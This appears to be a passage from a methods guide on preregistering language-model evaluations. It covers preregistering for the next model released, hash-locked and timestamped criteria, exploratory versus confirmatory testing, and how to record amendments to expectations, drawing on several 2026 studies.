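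If an evaluator chooses the analysis that gives the desired result, readers can't detect this by repeating the published test, because the same analysis will probably give the same result. Fixing the specification in advance prevents this choice, but it doesn't ensure that the test is good. For example, the test may use a story too bland to influence any model.

### Preregistering for the next model

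Publishing a plan before collecting data is called preregistration. In a study of people, it is convincing because the data don't exist yet. But anyone can query a released language model within minutes, so an evaluator could run the test first and register the plan afterwards.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to reduce p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Researchers would develop their procedure on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They would then run the registered analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

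They tested the idea on two tasks in which the true effect is zero, using 20 models from four companies. The 11 configurations varied the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of items per prompt. In one task, a model classifies 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI, and a configuration counts as a successful hack if it labels at least 3% as AI. In the other, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories. A configuration succeeds if it picks the second day at least 53% of the time, although the true share is about half.

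In the review task, 17 of the 23 successful hacks (74%) failed on the next model released, as did 32 of 44 (73%) in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had succeeded on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

Luck probably explains much of the diary result. A model choosing at random between the days in each of 100 pairs would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts, so most of its successes would not recur. In the full results, 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached the 53% threshold. After a success on one model, the next model also reached it in 12 of 44 cases (27%), so success on one model barely predicted success on the next. Only two of the 44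 successes reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for conventional significance with 100 pairs. The review task gives better evidence that the configurations themselves have effects, since about 12% of all combinations succeeded there, compared with 26% of those that followed a success.

Testing the same model on fresh items would also have exposed lucky results. Thomas and colleagues compare testing the next model with repeating the test on the same model only for real effects, which both methods detected about equally often. Using a new model also proves that nobody could have seen its outputs when the researchers registered the plan. Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan doesn't give this protection. At least one configuration succeeded on four of the six models released after the registration.

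The protocol suits a general claim, such as "current models ignore hardship stories". The median wait for an eligible model was only about ten days. But the refund shop needs to evaluate the model it uses now, so the closest substitute is to test that model on new requests that nobody has yet run through it.

Thomas and colleagues also provide a template based on the eight fields of AsPredicted, a website for registering studies.

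| Field | What to state for a language model |
|---|---|
| Data collected yet? | No, because the model for the final test is not yet released |
| Hypothesis | The expected effect, the eligible models and the rule for choosing among them |
| Dependent variable | A formula over valid outputs, with a definition of "valid" |
| Conditions | Prompt text, sampling settings, and whether items run singly or in batches |
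| Analyses | The exact tests and how to interpret them |
| Exclusions | How to treat invalid outputs, and how many of them disqualify a model |
| Sample size | The number of items and the version of the data set |
| Other | Follow-up models, and what to do if a model is withdrawn or a new family appears |

The rule for eligible models has to be precise enough that an outsider could apply it to any new release. For example, it could set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The template has no separate fields for validating an edit or choosing a control, so for a sensitivity test these details would have to go under conditions and exclusions.

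A researcher could still register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations, while the Open Science Framework, another registry, makes every plan public after a set period.

### Two ways of locking the criteria

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether three models could work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, such as one in which force determines speed instead of acceleration. Before each round, Zhang put the predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts into one file, recorded its hash (a short code computed from the file's contents), and tagged that version in the version-control system git. An automated check recomputes the hash at every update and fails if even one character has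 changed.

If Zhang finds a flaw in a criterion after an experiment, he leaves the original file in place and creates a new version with its own hash and tag. Anyone reporting results under the new version has to state what changed. Two of the three worlds had a second locked round, in which the prompt also asked for the smallest possible set of rules. More attempts passed with the new prompt, and the headline results come from these second rounds. Readers can see that the prompt changed because both versions remain available.

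The locked rules also specified what to do when judges disagreed. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged every output. If they disagreed on more than 25% of a round's outputs, a human reviewed the disputed cases. Disagreement exceeded that limit in all three worlds. In the world based on Aristotle's physics, the reviewer agreed with the OpenAI judge in 14 of 17 disputed cases. In the world where force determines speed, the reviewer agreed with the Anthropic judge in 10 of 12. Without the rule, an evaluator could have kept whichever judge gave the preferred result in each world.

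A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not when that was, and the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history. For *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, Panossian (2026) therefore used timestamps from outside services. He had two OpenAI models translate short accounts of psychological theories into programs, to test whether the two models' programs would behave more alike if each account was a set of labelled instructions instead of connected prose.

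Panossian sealed the question, the criteria and the analysis on 4 August 2026. Under the sealed plan, a future number from a public random-number service run by NIST, the US standards institute, would decide which format each slot in the experiment received. The service published that number 1 hour and 54 minutes after the sealing, so nobody could have fitted the analysis to the assignment.

Under the sealed rules, an invalid run allows no scientific conclusion. A valid run counts as "supported" if it passes every criterion and "not supported" otherwise. The plan also fixed the sentence that Panossian could publish for each outcome. The experiment passed 19 of 108 criterion checks, and he published the verdict "not supported".

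When the test changed two of a program's inputs at once, the labelled format appeared to bring the two models' programs closer together. The effect was 0.52 on one scale (p = 0.001) but 0.07 on another, so it did not meet the plan's requirement of at least 0.15 on both. Without a requirement fixed in advance, an author could have chosen the first scale after seeing the results and presented 0.52 as the main finding.

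The verdict "not supported" is ambiguous because it covers both evidence against an effect and a lack of evidence. The experiment had only 16 independently randomised blocks and no positive control. The refund rule avoids this ambiguity by separating *violated* from *inconclusive*.

The sealed rules also left one decision to the author. Half of the experiment failed one of its 13 validity checks, because three evaluation runs had to restart after a local file check timed out. The software recorded that half as invalid, but Panossian reports it as valid and not supported, since the timeouts didn't affect the data. His reasoning is sensible, but a strict reading of the plan would make that half invalid. The overall hypothesis fails either way, because the other half was valid and also missed its criteria.

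A plan can prevent such disputes by allowing for minor accidents, and Panossian recommends a limited retry rule for future versions. The plan in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) similarly allows one change of graphics card and driver before the first replication call, but any later change stops the run.

### Finding failures nobody expected

A common objection is that evaluators can declare expectations only about failures they have already imagined. For example, the hardship story might leave every refund decision unchanged but lead the model to also promise a free replacement. Under the specification above, the model would still meet the expectation.

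The solution is to separate exploration from confirmation. The evaluator first runs the edit on one set of requests, reads the replies without a fixed list of faults, and tries different measures freely. Suppose 7 of 100 replies promise a replacement when the story is included, and none do when it is left out. The evaluator then states a new expectation, that adding the story should not lead to promises beyond the refund, along with a rule for recognising such promises and a tolerance. The final test uses new requests. Rerunning the same 100 requests would not be enough, because something peculiar to them may have caused the promises.

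The 7% from the first stage is probably too high, since the evaluator noticed the fault that stood out among many possible ones. The final estimate should therefore use only the new requests. Exploration also needs enough requests to find rare faults. A fault that affects 1% of requests has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 requests and a 95% chance in 300.

Some discoveries don't need a second stage. If one reply reveals another customer's address, the model has made a serious error, and the evaluator should report it immediately. The evaluator still needs to confirm any claim about how often this happens or whether the story causes it.

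After analysing its development data, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, fixed 13 expected outcomes, including their direction and limits on their size. It also wrote replacement text for each claim in case it failed, then scored the test data once. Nine of the 13 outcomes came out exactly as declared. Because the limits came from the development data, the other four claims would have looked just as well supported without the test data.

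### Amending a faulty expectation

Sometimes the declared expectation is wrong. Suppose the shop's full terms allow 45 days for holiday purchases, and 60 of the 400 requests are for such purchases. After Edit B, the model correctly grants these 60 refunds, but the test expects a denial. If the grant rate falls by 97 points on the other 340 requests, it falls by only about 82 points overall, and the verdict is *violated*. Once the evaluator corrects the expectation for the holiday purchases, the verdict for the remaining 340 is *met*.

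The correction is justified because the terms applied regardless of what the model answered. But evaluators are more likely to look for such mistakes when they dislike the result. The evaluator should therefore check the terms for all 400 requests, including those that passed, and apply the correction to every model in the comparison. The evaluator should also keep the original specification and its verdict on record, and note in the new version the date of the change, the reason for it, and whether the person who proposed it had already seen any outputs.

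The work to be redone depends on what changed.

| Amendment | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Extraction rule or other judge setting | Rescore all saved replies, for every version and model, and repeat the check against hand labels |
| Expected relation | Relabel every item the correction covers and recalculate; use fresh items if the outputs suggested the new expectation |
| Text of an edit | Validate the new edits and run them, with new source and control runs if conditions may have changed |
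| Instructions, temperature or model version | Rerun every version of every request |
| Tolerance or decision rule, after seeing results | Label the existing result exploratory and test the new rule on fresh items |

If the evaluator finds a mistake in the specification before collecting any outputs, a new dated version is enough. Adding a model later doesn't require changes to earlier results. *Gubernaut* (2026) registered an extension of this kind separately, so that the extension could add results for a fourth model family but not alter those for the first three.

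Publishing the planned and actual analyses side by side lets readers see whether a change mattered. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical advice, does this for each hypothesis. For one hypothesis, the plan excluded empty replies, but the analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty replies a score of 4 on the scale for harmful omissions. Under the original plan, five of the six models would have passed the test and GPT-5.2 would not have (p = 0.08). The paper also lists a planned check of the scoring prompt that the researchers never carried out, because only seven physician-rated replies had the scores it needed.
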